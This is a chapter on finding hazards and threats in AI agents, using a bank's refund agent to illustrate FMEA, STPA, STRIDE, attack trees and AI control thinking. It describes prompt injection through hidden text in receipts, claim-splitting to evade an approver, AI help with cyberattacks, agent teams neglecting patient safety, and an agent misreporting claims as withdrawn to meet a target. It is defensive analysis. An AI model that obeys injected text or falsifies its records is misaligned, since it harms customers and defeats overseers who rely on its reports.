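The bank still has to decide where to draw the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, advise analysts to include the parts over which the system's designers have some control. In their example, the engineers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind, but they can control the release of radioactive material that the wind might carry to a city. Similarly, the bank can't control what customers put in their attachments, but it can control what the agent does with them, so its boundary should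 include the receipt reader, the agent, the approver and the approver's screen. If the bank drew the boundary around the software alone, its analysts would have no reason to ask what the approver can see.

### Why general-purpose models are hard to describe

Engineers who analyse a power grid can list its generators, lines and transformers, estimate how often each fails and combine the results. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that modern AI models do not divide into parts in this way, and that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or a new release can change how they make decisions. According to Touzet and colleagues, the difficulty arises because developers make these models by fitting a huge number of variables to data, and so have no blueprint of the model's internal logic.

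A general-purpose model also has no single intended use. Ziosi and colleagues add that firms adapt and reuse the same model across sectors, which blurs the distinction between a system's producers and its users. There is no standard way to list everything such a composite system depends on, although some researchers and agencies have proposed an "AI bill of materials", similar to a manufacturer's parts list. Failures at the points where suppliers' products meet are therefore easy to overlook, since each firm may assume that another has checked for them.

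The bank is in a better position than the developer because it has one purpose, one set of tools and one group of customers. However, a model given a narrow job keeps its other abilities. The refund agent can still explain consumer law, write code or follow an instruction it finds in a document. The bank could never list everything the model might do, but it can list every tool and record the model has access to, so tools and access are the easiest place for it to start. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what models are able and inclined to do, and cover the tools, access and setting less systematically.

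Analysts can divide the agent's work into steps and ask what would happen if each one went wrong, even though they can't take the model itself apart. The agent has to receive a claim, read the attachments, find the payment, apply the rules, decide, pay the claim or pass it on, and inform the customer.

### Ways of searching for failures

Checklists and risk taxonomies, which sort known risks into categories, are the easiest place to begin. Examples include NIST's list of twelve generative AI risks and the AI Risk Repository. A team can use them to check for dangers that other people have already met, such as leaks of personal data. They are weak on risks specific to the system, and a long list can give a false sense of completeness. Wisakanto and colleagues instead use a taxonomy to prompt new ideas. Their analysts work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions its surroundings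 make possible and the areas of life it could affect. The refund agent can read images and order payments, so an analyst might ask which payments an image could cause it to order.

Incident databases supply real cases, often with causes that nobody would have thought of in a meeting. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many such databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent events that attracted public attention. For example, the news will cover a chatbot that insults a customer but not the refusal of a €40 refund. The bank may learn more from the complaints it received when clerks decided the claims, though those can't include failures that only an AI system would produce.

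In structured brainstorming, a facilitator leads people from different departments through a set of prompts. One version, the Structured What-If Technique, uses questions such as "What if the receipt is in Portuguese?", "What if the customer has died?" and "What if the payment system is down when the agent makes its decision?" The method is quick and draws on knowledge that nobody has written down. Its results depend on who takes part, and a confident manager can steer everyone else away from an awkward subject.

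A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, relies less on inspiration. The team states what should happen and then applies a fixed series of guide words to it. Suppose the intention is that the agent pays a customer the amount of a valid claim within ten days:

- No: the customer receives nothing.
- More: the customer receives too much.
- Less: the customer receives too little.
- Reverse: the agent takes money from the customer.
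- Other than: someone else receives the money.
- Late: the money arrives after ten days.

The word "no" leads even an unimaginative team to wrongful refusal. HAZOP works less well when the intention is at fault. If the bank's rules unfairly exclude customers who have lost their receipts, the team will find no deviation in an agent that applies the rules perfectly.

Customers can point out faults in the rules themselves. The bank could interview people whose claims its clerks refused, or ask a debt adviser what happens to a family whose €300 arrives three weeks late. People who live with the consequences of a system often understand them better than its designers do. But they rarely know how the software works, and they can't report harm they haven't noticed, such as a leak of their data. Many frameworks recommend consulting these people, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, systematic methods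 for doing so remain limited or underused.

The methods so far can all be done on paper, but exploratory red teaming needs a working system. Testers work without a fixed script, trying to make the agent misbehave and following up anything odd. They might discover that it treats a note in the margin of a receipt as an instruction, which no one had suspected. Such a discovery proves the failure is possible but gives little idea of how often it would happen in ordinary use. If the testers find nothing, that is weak evidence of safety, because they have tried only a tiny share of possible inputs and the next version of the model may respond differently.

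### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, a team maps a process and works out how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. The members then score every failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. A high score is bad on all three scales, so a 10 for detection means that existing checks would almost never catch the failure before it did harm. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number, or RPN:

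RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Here are three of the many rows that a team might write for the refund agent.

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Existing check | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys hidden instructions in an attachment | White text on a white page orders it to pay | A fraudster receives money | None for payments up to €500 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
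| Agent misreads the amount | Blurred photograph | Customer receives too much or too little | Automatic comparison with the bank's payment record | 4 | 7 | 3 | 84 |
| Agent refuses a valid claim | Wrong date taken from a receipt | Customer goes without the money | Complaints, if customers make them | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 |

The detection column is especially useful for oversight. Misread amounts are the most common of these failures, but the bank's own records reveal most of them. Wrongful refusals score 8 because the bank learns of them only if the customer complains.

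The final column is much less reliable. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) points out that the scores are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three ranks has no clear meaning.

Suppose the bank defines an occurrence score of 3 as one claim in 100,000, a score of 5 as one in 1,000 and a score of 7 as one in 100. With 10,000 claims a month, failures with these scores would happen about once in ten months, ten times a month and 100 times a month, respectively. A failure that scores 5 is therefore a hundred times as frequent as one that scores 3, but a failure that scores 7 is only ten times as frequent as one that scores 5. In the multiplication, a score of 5 counts only 1.67 times as much as a score of 3.

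Small changes in the scores can also reorder the list. If the team gave hidden instructions a severity of 9 instead of 8, their RPN would rise from 216 to 243 and overtake the 240 for wrongful refusal. The team might make that change after a short argument or because somebody reworded the scale, and the bank would then have a new top priority even though the agent had not changed.

Very different failures can have the same RPN. Suppose the agent sometimes sends refunds to accounts that customers have closed, and the team scores this failure 6 on every scale. Its RPN is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, the same as for hidden instructions. The refund failure is moderately serious, fairly common and fairly hard to notice, while hidden instructions are serious, rare and almost invisible. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence applies here too, and multiplying by a third factor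 loses even more information. Shebl and colleagues cite a calculation by Bowles that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products.

A team can avoid these problems by keeping the three scores separate instead of multiplying them. It might first discuss every failure mode with a severity of 8 or more, however rare, and then every one with a detection score of 8 or more. Hidden instructions would come up in both discussions, and wrongful refusals would come up in the second.

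Even with better scoring, an FMEA team may overlook harm that requires two failures together, because it examines one failure at a time. Fault trees help with this because they show how failures combine. The team may also overlook harm that occurs when every part works as its designers intended.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson and Thomas describe how car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill because rental cars on board would not start when they reached port. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The ferry's movement triggered the devices, which worked as designed, so an engineer looking for a broken part would have found none.

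System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant to find accidents of this kind as well as ordinary breakdowns. It treats safety as a control problem, in which someone or something must keep the system within certain limits and needs the right information to do so. The analysis has four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** Analysts begin with the losses that the people concerned want to avoid. These can include anything they value, so the bank does not have to stretch a definition of harm to cover money or privacy. It might choose three:

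- L-1: Customers lose money that the bank owes them.
- L-2: The bank loses money to people who have no right to it.
- L-3: Strangers obtain customers' personal data.

The analysts then look for hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For the bank, H-1 might be "a valid claim remains unpaid after ten days", which leads to L-1, and H-2 "a payment goes to someone with no right to it", which leads to L-2. A third would cover personal data. "The agent misreads a receipt" is a cause within one component, not a hazard, and starting from it would narrow the search too early.

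Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the bank must pay every valid claim within ten days. Leveson and Thomas recommend another constraint for when the hazard occurs anyway, which here is that the bank must detect any unpaid valid claim and pay it. The analysts can now see that the bank has no way to detect these claims, even though they haven't yet considered any causes.

**The control structure.** The next step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. At the top, the refunds manager sets the rules and can suspend the agent. The approver accepts or rejects payments above €500. The agent orders smaller payments itself, and the payment system carries them out. For feedback, the payment system confirms each payment to the agent, the approver receives the agent's summaries of large claims, and the manager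 receives monthly payment totals. No arrow carries information about refusals to the approver or the manager. Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing the diagram can make such flaws obvious.

The analysts now look for unsafe control actions by considering four ways each command could lead to a hazard. The controller may fail to give the command when it is needed, or give it when it does harm. It may give the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. If the command lasts for some time, the controller may also end it too soon or continue it too long.

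| Controller and command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: pay a claim of up to €500 | Claim is valid (H-1) | Receipt is forged (H-2) | Pays before checking whether the shop has already refunded the customer (H-2) | Does not apply to a single act |
| Approver: accept a payment above €500 | Claim is valid (H-1) | Receipt is forged (H-2) | Accepts a valid claim after the ten days have passed (H-1) | Does not apply to a single act |
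| Manager: suspend the agent | Agent is paying forged claims (H-2) | No clerks are free to take over (H-1) | Acts only after a week of wrongful payments (H-2) | Lifts the suspension before anyone has corrected the fault (H-2) |

Leveson and Thomas say these four categories are provably complete, but this claim covers only the categories. Every entry also needs a context, such as a forged receipt, and the analysts have to think of the contexts themselves.

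**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts explain how each unsafe action could happen. STPA treats the human approver like any other controller, with a mental model of the situation, rules for making decisions, and feedback. Suppose the approver accepts a claim for €800 with a forged receipt. The agent's summary reads "receipt matches payment", and the approver takes this to mean that the receipt is genuine, but the agent has only compared the amount and the date with the bank's records. The screen does not show the receipt, and the written procedure is to check the amount. Both the agent and the approver have followed their instructions, so telling the approver to be more careful would achieve little. The bank needs to show the receipt on the screen and make someone responsible for judging whether it is genuine.

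The agent's refusals can have a similar explanation. A customer buys a kettle on 5 June, it breaks, and they file a claim on 20 June, within the 30-day limit. The receipt reader writes the month first, as its documentation states, so it gives the purchase date as 06/05. The agent reads this as 6 May and refuses the claim as too old. Each program works as intended, so an FMEA that examined them separately could easily miss the problem.

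Analysts also have to consider commands that are correct but have no effect. For example, the approver correctly rejects a suspicious claim for €900, but the customer resubmits it as two claims for €450 and the agent pays both.

This last step leaves the most to the analyst's judgement. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly because beginners may get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

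### Failures between agents

Suppose the bank replaces its agent with three: one to read receipts, one to apply the rules and one to make payments. Each might do its own job well while none checks whether honest customers get their money. Leveson and Thomas warn of this diffusion of responsibility when several controllers act on the same process, and recent experiments have found it in teams of AI agents.

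In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. One task was to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

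Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did, and the size of the gap depended on the model. It was about 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did discover it. Across all five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers controlled for these three differences, the gap fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap on the sepsis task,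 though this kind of statistical analysis can't completely rule out other causes.

The explanation fits a second task less well. In this task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to balance attracting readers against limiting misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, by 12 to 17 points for four of the five models, but testing, discovery and fixes consistently explained part of the gap for only one of them. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, although it had the largest on the sepsis task. Analysts therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on a different task. All five models came from Anthropic, so other developers' models may behave differently.

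An FMEA of each programmer's work could have missed this failure, because every module might meet its specification while the whole program let patients go untreated. Analysts who study a team of agents should describe at least some failures at the level of the team's final result, and test the assembled system for them. They should also ask which agent is assigned to check that result. In the experiments, having the agents review one another's work did not reliably prevent such failures. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and had the authority to change any part of it.

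### How complete and repeatable the results are

If hazard identification worked like a laboratory measurement, two competent teams would produce much the same list. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, tested this in an English hospital trust. Two teams with members from several professions separately carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises the results:

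| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total of all RPNs | 1,165 | 4,518 | – |

The teams also disagreed about the five most important failures. Together they found about 83 failure modes, so each missed about 33 that the other found.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many failure modes both teams missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Team 1 found 17 of Team 2's 50 failure modes, or 34 per cent. If Team 1 also found 34 per cent of all the failure modes that exist, its own list of 50 implies a total of about 147, of which about 64 are on neither list. This assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure mode was equally easy to find. Both teams will have found the obvious ones, so the true total could be higher. It could also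 be lower, because the teams may have described some of the same failures so differently that nobody matched them. With only two teams the estimate is very uncertain, but it is a reason to doubt that any single team's list is nearly complete.

In their later study, Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the type of failure that staff reported most often. An omitted dose, like a refund that never arrives, is easy to miss for a team that maps only what people do. The comparison is imperfect, because staff don't report every incident. A senior doctor who reviewed the analysis found further gaps, including failures to check for allergies. But such reviewers are hard to recruit. The researchers approached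 56 people, and only three replied with comments.

FMEA also takes a lot of time. Westgard reports that Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, calculated from published hospital studies that a typical analysis takes eight people eight 90-minute meetings, or 96 working hours. Shebl and colleagues still think the method helps people from different professions map and understand a process. Their evidence counts mainly against relying on a single team's list or on the RPNs.

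STPA may find more scenarios than older methods, but the evidence is limited. Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA, state that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran an independent test, reported in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. In it, 21 students applied STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis to the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision warning system. The students identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA but also needed more time, which contradicts the claim about cost, at least for beginners. They rated the three methods as about equally easy to use. A count of requirements does not show how many of them matter, and experienced engineers might get different results.

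Language models could reduce the effort this work takes. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a free tool that uses them to carry out parts of an STPA, and reports high accuracy in tests on existing analyses by engineers and researchers. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results from an industrial test. They collected 3,000 hazard analyses by safety engineers in the car industry, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not, and set aside 1,000 to test nine language models. Each model received a driving situation, including the speed, the weather and the other road users, and had to describe the hazard and the people at risk, then rate the danger under the industry's safety standard.

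Most of the models were very good at identifying the people at risk. They were much worse at explaining how the malfunction would lead to danger in the particular situation, where no model scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues found that the models often left out critical details of the situation. But the models' hazard descriptions were often plausible, so a hurried reviewer might accept them.

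The ratings were also poor. For the overall safety class, the best model scored 0.261 on a measure for which 1 is perfect. The most worrying errors made dangerous situations look harmless. The models judged that no safety class was necessary in about 15 per cent of the cases to which engineers had assigned one. When Wu and colleagues told the models to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41 per cent. Stronger models have come out since the test, so these results may understate what language models can now do.

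The engineers who checked the reference answers for Wu and colleagues agreed on about 90 per cent of them. The hospital teams agreed far less, but they had the harder task of writing their lists from nothing, while the engineers reviewed existing answers. Agreement among reviewers is weak evidence that a list is complete, because people who read the same list may all overlook what is missing from it.

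The bank would do better to have two teams list hazards independently, then merge the lists and compare the result with its complaints file. A language model could supply a third list with little effort. Some of its entries will be wrong and an employee can delete them, but one useful entry that both teams missed would justify the work. This should preferably be a different model from the one that runs the refund agent, since a model may miss a hazard for the same reason that it creates one.

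## Modelling attackers, misuse and AI systems that act against instructions

Fraudsters change their methods when the bank changes its checks, whereas accidental causes of error, such as the blurred photographs that lead the refund agent to misread some amounts, don't adapt to the bank's improvements. When someone intends the harm, analysts therefore have to ask what that person wants, what they can do and how they would respond to each safeguard.

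### Why past frequencies mislead

Suppose the bank finds that nearly all of last year's forged receipts supported claims above €300, so it has a clerk examine only those claims. (All figures for the bank are again illustrative.) The fraudsters notice that their large claims now fail and start claiming €290. The bank's finding was correct, but it described how fraudsters behaved before the check existed.

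An attacker can also turn a rare error into a frequent one. If the agent accepts one altered receipt in 1,000, a fraudster who discovers which alteration works will use it in every claim, and the success rate will rise from 0.1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. For the same reason, a year without hidden instructions in attachments is weak evidence that none will appear in the month after somebody publishes the method.

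Past attacks are still good evidence of what attackers want and can do. But an analysis of attackers goes out of date faster than an analysis of accidents, so the bank should repeat it whenever it changes a safeguard or hears of a new attack method. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

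### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

Security engineers have a standard procedure for this work. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) summarises it with four questions from the engineer Adam Shostack: what the team is building, what can go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the team has done a good enough job.

The team begins by listing its assets, meaning anything an attacker might want to take, change or block. The bank's list would include the money in the refunds account, customers' payment records, the refund rules and the logs. It should also include the agent, because anyone who controls the agent can spend the bank's money without breaking into the account.

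In October 2026, an attacker used an engineer's compromised computer and an internal AI tool at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance to take control of two developers' systems, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). Nine days later, the attacker began a theft of about $6.3 billion. A team that had listed only cryptocurrency and passwords as assets would have had no reason to ask what an intruder could do with that tool.

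Next, the team draws a data flow diagram. *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, describes its four elements: external entities such as customers, processes such as the agent, data stores such as the payment records, and the data flows between them. The diagram resembles the control diagram in STPA, but its arrows represent data instead of commands and feedback.

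The team then marks the trust boundaries, which are the places where data or commands pass between parties that the bank trusts to different degrees. A customer's attachment crosses one when it reaches the agent, and so does the text returned by the supplier's receipt reader. Other boundaries lie between the agent and the payment system, between the agent and the approver's screen, and between the bank's staff and the refund rules.

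Language models complicate this step because the refund agent receives the bank's instructions and the customer's words together as text, and it may follow the customer's words instead of the bank's instructions. The bank can tell the model to ignore instructions in attachments, but it can't be sure the model always will. It therefore needs a firmer check at the next boundary, where ordinary software can compare each payment order with the bank's records before any money moves.

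The team should also write down its assumptions, for example that the receipt reader's supplier has not suffered a break-in. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) observes that analysts usually leave such assumptions implicit.

### The six STRIDE categories

Microsoft developed STRIDE, whose name comes from the initials of six threat categories. Analysts ask which categories apply to each element of the diagram. External entities are open to spoofing and repudiation, data flows and data stores to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes to all six. For each match, the analysts consult a checklist of more specific threats and keep those that are possible under their assumptions.

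| Category | Who, and why | Boundary | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | A fraudster claims as another customer to collect that customer's refund | Customer to bank | A second login check, and refunds only to the account that made the purchase |
| Tampering: altering data | A customer raises the amount on a receipt to receive more | Attachment to agent | Automatic comparison with the payment record |
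| Repudiation: denying an action | An employee approves a friend's false claim and later denies it | Approver to payment system | A log of approvals that employees cannot edit |
| Information disclosure: obtaining private data | A former partner wants to know what a customer has bought | Agent to claimant | Access only to the payments of the customer who has logged in |
| Denial of service: making a system unavailable | An extortionist floods the bank with claims so that honest customers wait | Customer to bank | A limit on claims per customer, and clerks who can take over |
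| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one should not have | A fraudster uses text in an attachment to make the agent order a payment | Attachment to agent, then agent to payment system | A separate program that checks every order before the payment system carries it out |

Some abuses don't fit these categories well. For example, a customer who splits a large claim to avoid the approver uses their own name and does nothing the system forbids. Wrongful refusal doesn't fit either, because it needs no attacker, so the bank still needs FMEA or STPA to find accidental failures.

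### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal instead of the parts of the system. The analysts write the goal at the top and the ways of achieving it underneath, then divide each of these into smaller steps. At an "or" branch the attacker needs only one of the steps below it, and at an "and" branch they need them all. If the analysts can estimate what each step would cost the attacker, they can work out the cheapest route:

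cost of an "or" branch = the lowest cost among its steps

cost of an "and" branch = the sum of the costs of its steps

Suppose a fraudster wants a refund they are not owed. They could spend €20 forging a receipt or €5,000 bribing an employee. They could also claim as another customer, but would then need both a stolen password (€150) and a way past the second login check (€400), for a total of €550. Forging a receipt is the cheapest route, so the fraud would still cost only €20 if employees became twice as expensive to bribe.

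Now suppose the bank starts confirming receipts with the shops, which raises the cost of a successful forgery to €2,000. The cheapest route is then to claim as another customer. The bank should expect more such attempts even if it saw hardly any last year, and it could ask someone to review unusual logins before the attempts begin.

The costs in such a tree are guesses, and attackers don't always choose the cheapest route. The tree also omits any route the analysts didn't think of. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre in which 63 students used attack trees and misuse cases (written accounts of how someone could abuse each function of a system). The results suggest that people find more threats with attack trees, but the experiment didn't check whether those threats were correct.

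### Catalogues of attacks on AI

Analysts who have never attacked an AI system can consult catalogues of the methods attackers use. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of cyberattacks called ATT&CK. It divides attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*). MITRE's ATLAS organises attacks on AI systems in the same way and adds case studies. An analyst at the bank could check whether each ATLAS technique would work against the refund agent.

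NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, is closer to a classification scheme. For generative AI, the 2025 edition covers four classes of attack: evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse. In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input that leads the model to make an error, such as a receipt the agent misreads in the customer's favour. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, which fraudsters might attempt if the bank trained its next agent on past claims. Privacy attacks extract information about people or about the model itself, and misuse attacks get a model to produce something its safeguards are meant to prevent.

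The November draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker's knowledge can affect the chance of detection. For example, a fraudster who knows which receipt reader a bank uses can practise on a copy, while one who doesn't has to experiment on the bank's own system, where someone may notice.

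The draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately (NIST, 2026). NIST is accepting comments on it until 18 December. An index gives the bank, its suppliers and an auditor a common reference for each attack. If a supplier says it has tested for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material the model will read, the bank can check which entries the tests covered. But like the lists of hazards in the previous section, a catalogue contains only attacks that people have already discovered, and attackers can read it too.

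### How complete STRIDE analyses are

Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE with 57 final-year master's students in computer science, who worked in teams to analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers. Experts then compared the threats each team identified with those in STRIDE's checklists that applied to the system. In the third year of the study, the teams analysed a version with login and access controls.

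| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students and teams | 41 in 10 teams | 16 in 4 teams |
| Average time per team | 25 hours | 74 hours |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Existing threats that the team overlooked | 64% | 69% |

The hourly figure of 1.8 falls to 0.9 when the time the students spent documenting the threats is included. Results also varied greatly between teams, with one finding 53 correct threats and another only 8. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the method as easy to moderately difficult and did not realise how much they had missed. Teams that considered the search for threats harder tended to do better at it.

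Professionals might do better than students, and the study tested only one system. However, these students had more than seven hours of lectures, while most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly had no more than two hours of training in threat modelling. The study may also understate how much the teams missed, because it counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in STRIDE's own checklists.

The exercise still improved the students' work. Beforehand, the teams assumed that the system had some way to verify its users. Afterwards, they specified passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and monitoring of login requests for signs of an attack.

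AI could reduce the labour of writing up threats. Applying every checklist to every element of the students' diagrams would have produced 214 threats on average, too many for most teams to write up by hand. An early Microsoft tool generated such a list automatically and left the user to prune it, and a language model can now write one tailored to the system. Quality is likely to be the problem. The language models that Wu and colleagues tested were poor at explaining how harm would come about, and many of the students' wrong entries were similarly too vague for anyone to judge whether the attack was feasible.

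One remedy is to test threats instead of only listing them. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes a June 2026 case in which attackers had AI agents search security research for new techniques, match them to known frameworks, try them in test environments and report the results. A bank could run the same cycle against a copy of its own refund system, with a person deciding which results need action.

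### Misuse against outsiders

The attackers discussed so far want something from the bank, but the developer of a general-purpose model must also consider people who use the model to harm someone else. The developer can't draw a data flow diagram for every possible victim, so its threat model describes the attacker instead: who they are, what they want, what resources they have, what steps lead to the harm, and which of those steps AI would make easier.

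Three criminals, for example, might want small foreign firms to pay false invoices. They have a few thousand euros and speak only their own language. They must choose the firms, find out who pays the invoices, write convincing messages, receive the payments and move the money before a bank freezes it. Writing in a foreign language is slow, so they manage ten messages a week. A language model could remove this bottleneck and let them send a thousand.

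The harm would not necessarily grow a hundredfold. If the criminals have only enough bank accounts to receive 20 payments a month, those accounts become the new bottleneck. The developer therefore has reason to test how much its model helps people write deceptive messages in bulk, and to look for users who do this. For banks, checks on newly opened accounts become more valuable. Testing whether the model can define invoice fraud would not help either of them much, because the criminals already know what it is.

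### Choosing which capabilities to test

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this reasoning to cyberattacks. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks and chose seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware. They then looked for the bottlenecks, partly by asking ten of Google's security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. The experts assumed a typical Google security specialist would do the work. The researchers converted the estimates into costs and defined a bottleneck as any phase that made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

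| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the malicious software or message | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8% | 4 of 13 |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to get in | 10% | 4 of 13 |
| Installation | Establishes a lasting presence | 3% | 2 of 13 |
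| Command and control | Communicates with the compromised system | 6% | 3 of 13 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 18% | 5 of 13 |

On these averages, a model that halved the cost of weaponisation would cut the total cost of an attack by 18 per cent, while one that eliminated the cost of installation would cut it by only 3 per cent. A developer with limited time should therefore test weaponisation first. Priorities also shift as AI improves. If weaponisation cost nothing, reconnaissance would make up about 30 per cent of the remaining cost, up from 19 per cent of the original total.

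Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 unpublished hacking challenges to match the bottlenecks and gave them to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025. It solved 11. It passed 40 per cent of the tests of operational security, such as avoiding detection, but only 6 per cent of the tests of exploiting software weaknesses. Most earlier testing had concentrated on exploitation and neglected evasion, so developers had been measuring the wrong skill for that model. The results gave overseers a reason to improve the detection of intruders already inside a network.

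The scores are now only of historical interest. GAO reports that attackers have begun to use AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. This is also a problem for the method, because an agent that links the stages saves the attacker work that isn't part of any single phase. A few of the 50 challenges did require the model to combine skills in a simulated network, and such tests have become more important.

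A single attack, on the software company SolarWinds, also had a large effect on the estimated averages. Without it, the share for actions on objectives falls from 18 to 11 per cent. Less skilled attackers could face quite different bottlenecks, because a step that is easy for a Google specialist may be impossible for a beginner. In February 2026, according to GAO, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services in a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords, and got in with credentials stolen in earlier incidents. Such an attacker needs help with ordinary tasks more than with advanced ones.

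Touzet and colleagues add that published scenarios rarely cover the whole chain from hazard to harm. The bottleneck analysis stops at the attacker's costs. To estimate risk, an analyst must also estimate how many more people would attack if attacks cost less, and how much damage they would do.

### A failing component or an adversary

Suppose a bank tells its AI agent to settle every claim within ten days, and the agent meets the target by closing difficult claims as "withdrawn by the customer". Neither the bank nor a fraudster asked it to do this.

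*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If an agent pays a fraudster because of hidden text in a receipt, that is an attack, not a control incident.

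People disagree about how to model an agent that behaves like this. One approach treats it as a failing component and attributes the false withdrawals to ordinary causes: the bank set a target for speed, gave the agent no way to report a claim it couldn't settle, and never asked customers whether they had withdrawn. An STPA team could find all three. The bank would then oversee the agent by estimating the failure rate from a random sample, correcting the instructions and measuring the rate again.

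The other approach treats the agent as an adversary, whether or not it is one. Researchers in AI control design safeguards that should work even if the model is trying to defeat them. They would ask what happens if the agent falsely closes claims, mainly where it expects nobody to look. The bank would then confirm withdrawals with customers, keep its logs where the agent can't edit them, and avoid relying on a second copy of the model to check the first.

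The component approach is unreliable when the failures depend on the checks. If two reviewers each miss one false withdrawal in ten, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in 100. But if the agent's false entries are most convincing in the cases that are hard to verify, the reviewers will tend to miss the same ones, and both could miss as many as one in ten. Similarly, failure rates from tests predict the rate in use only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings.

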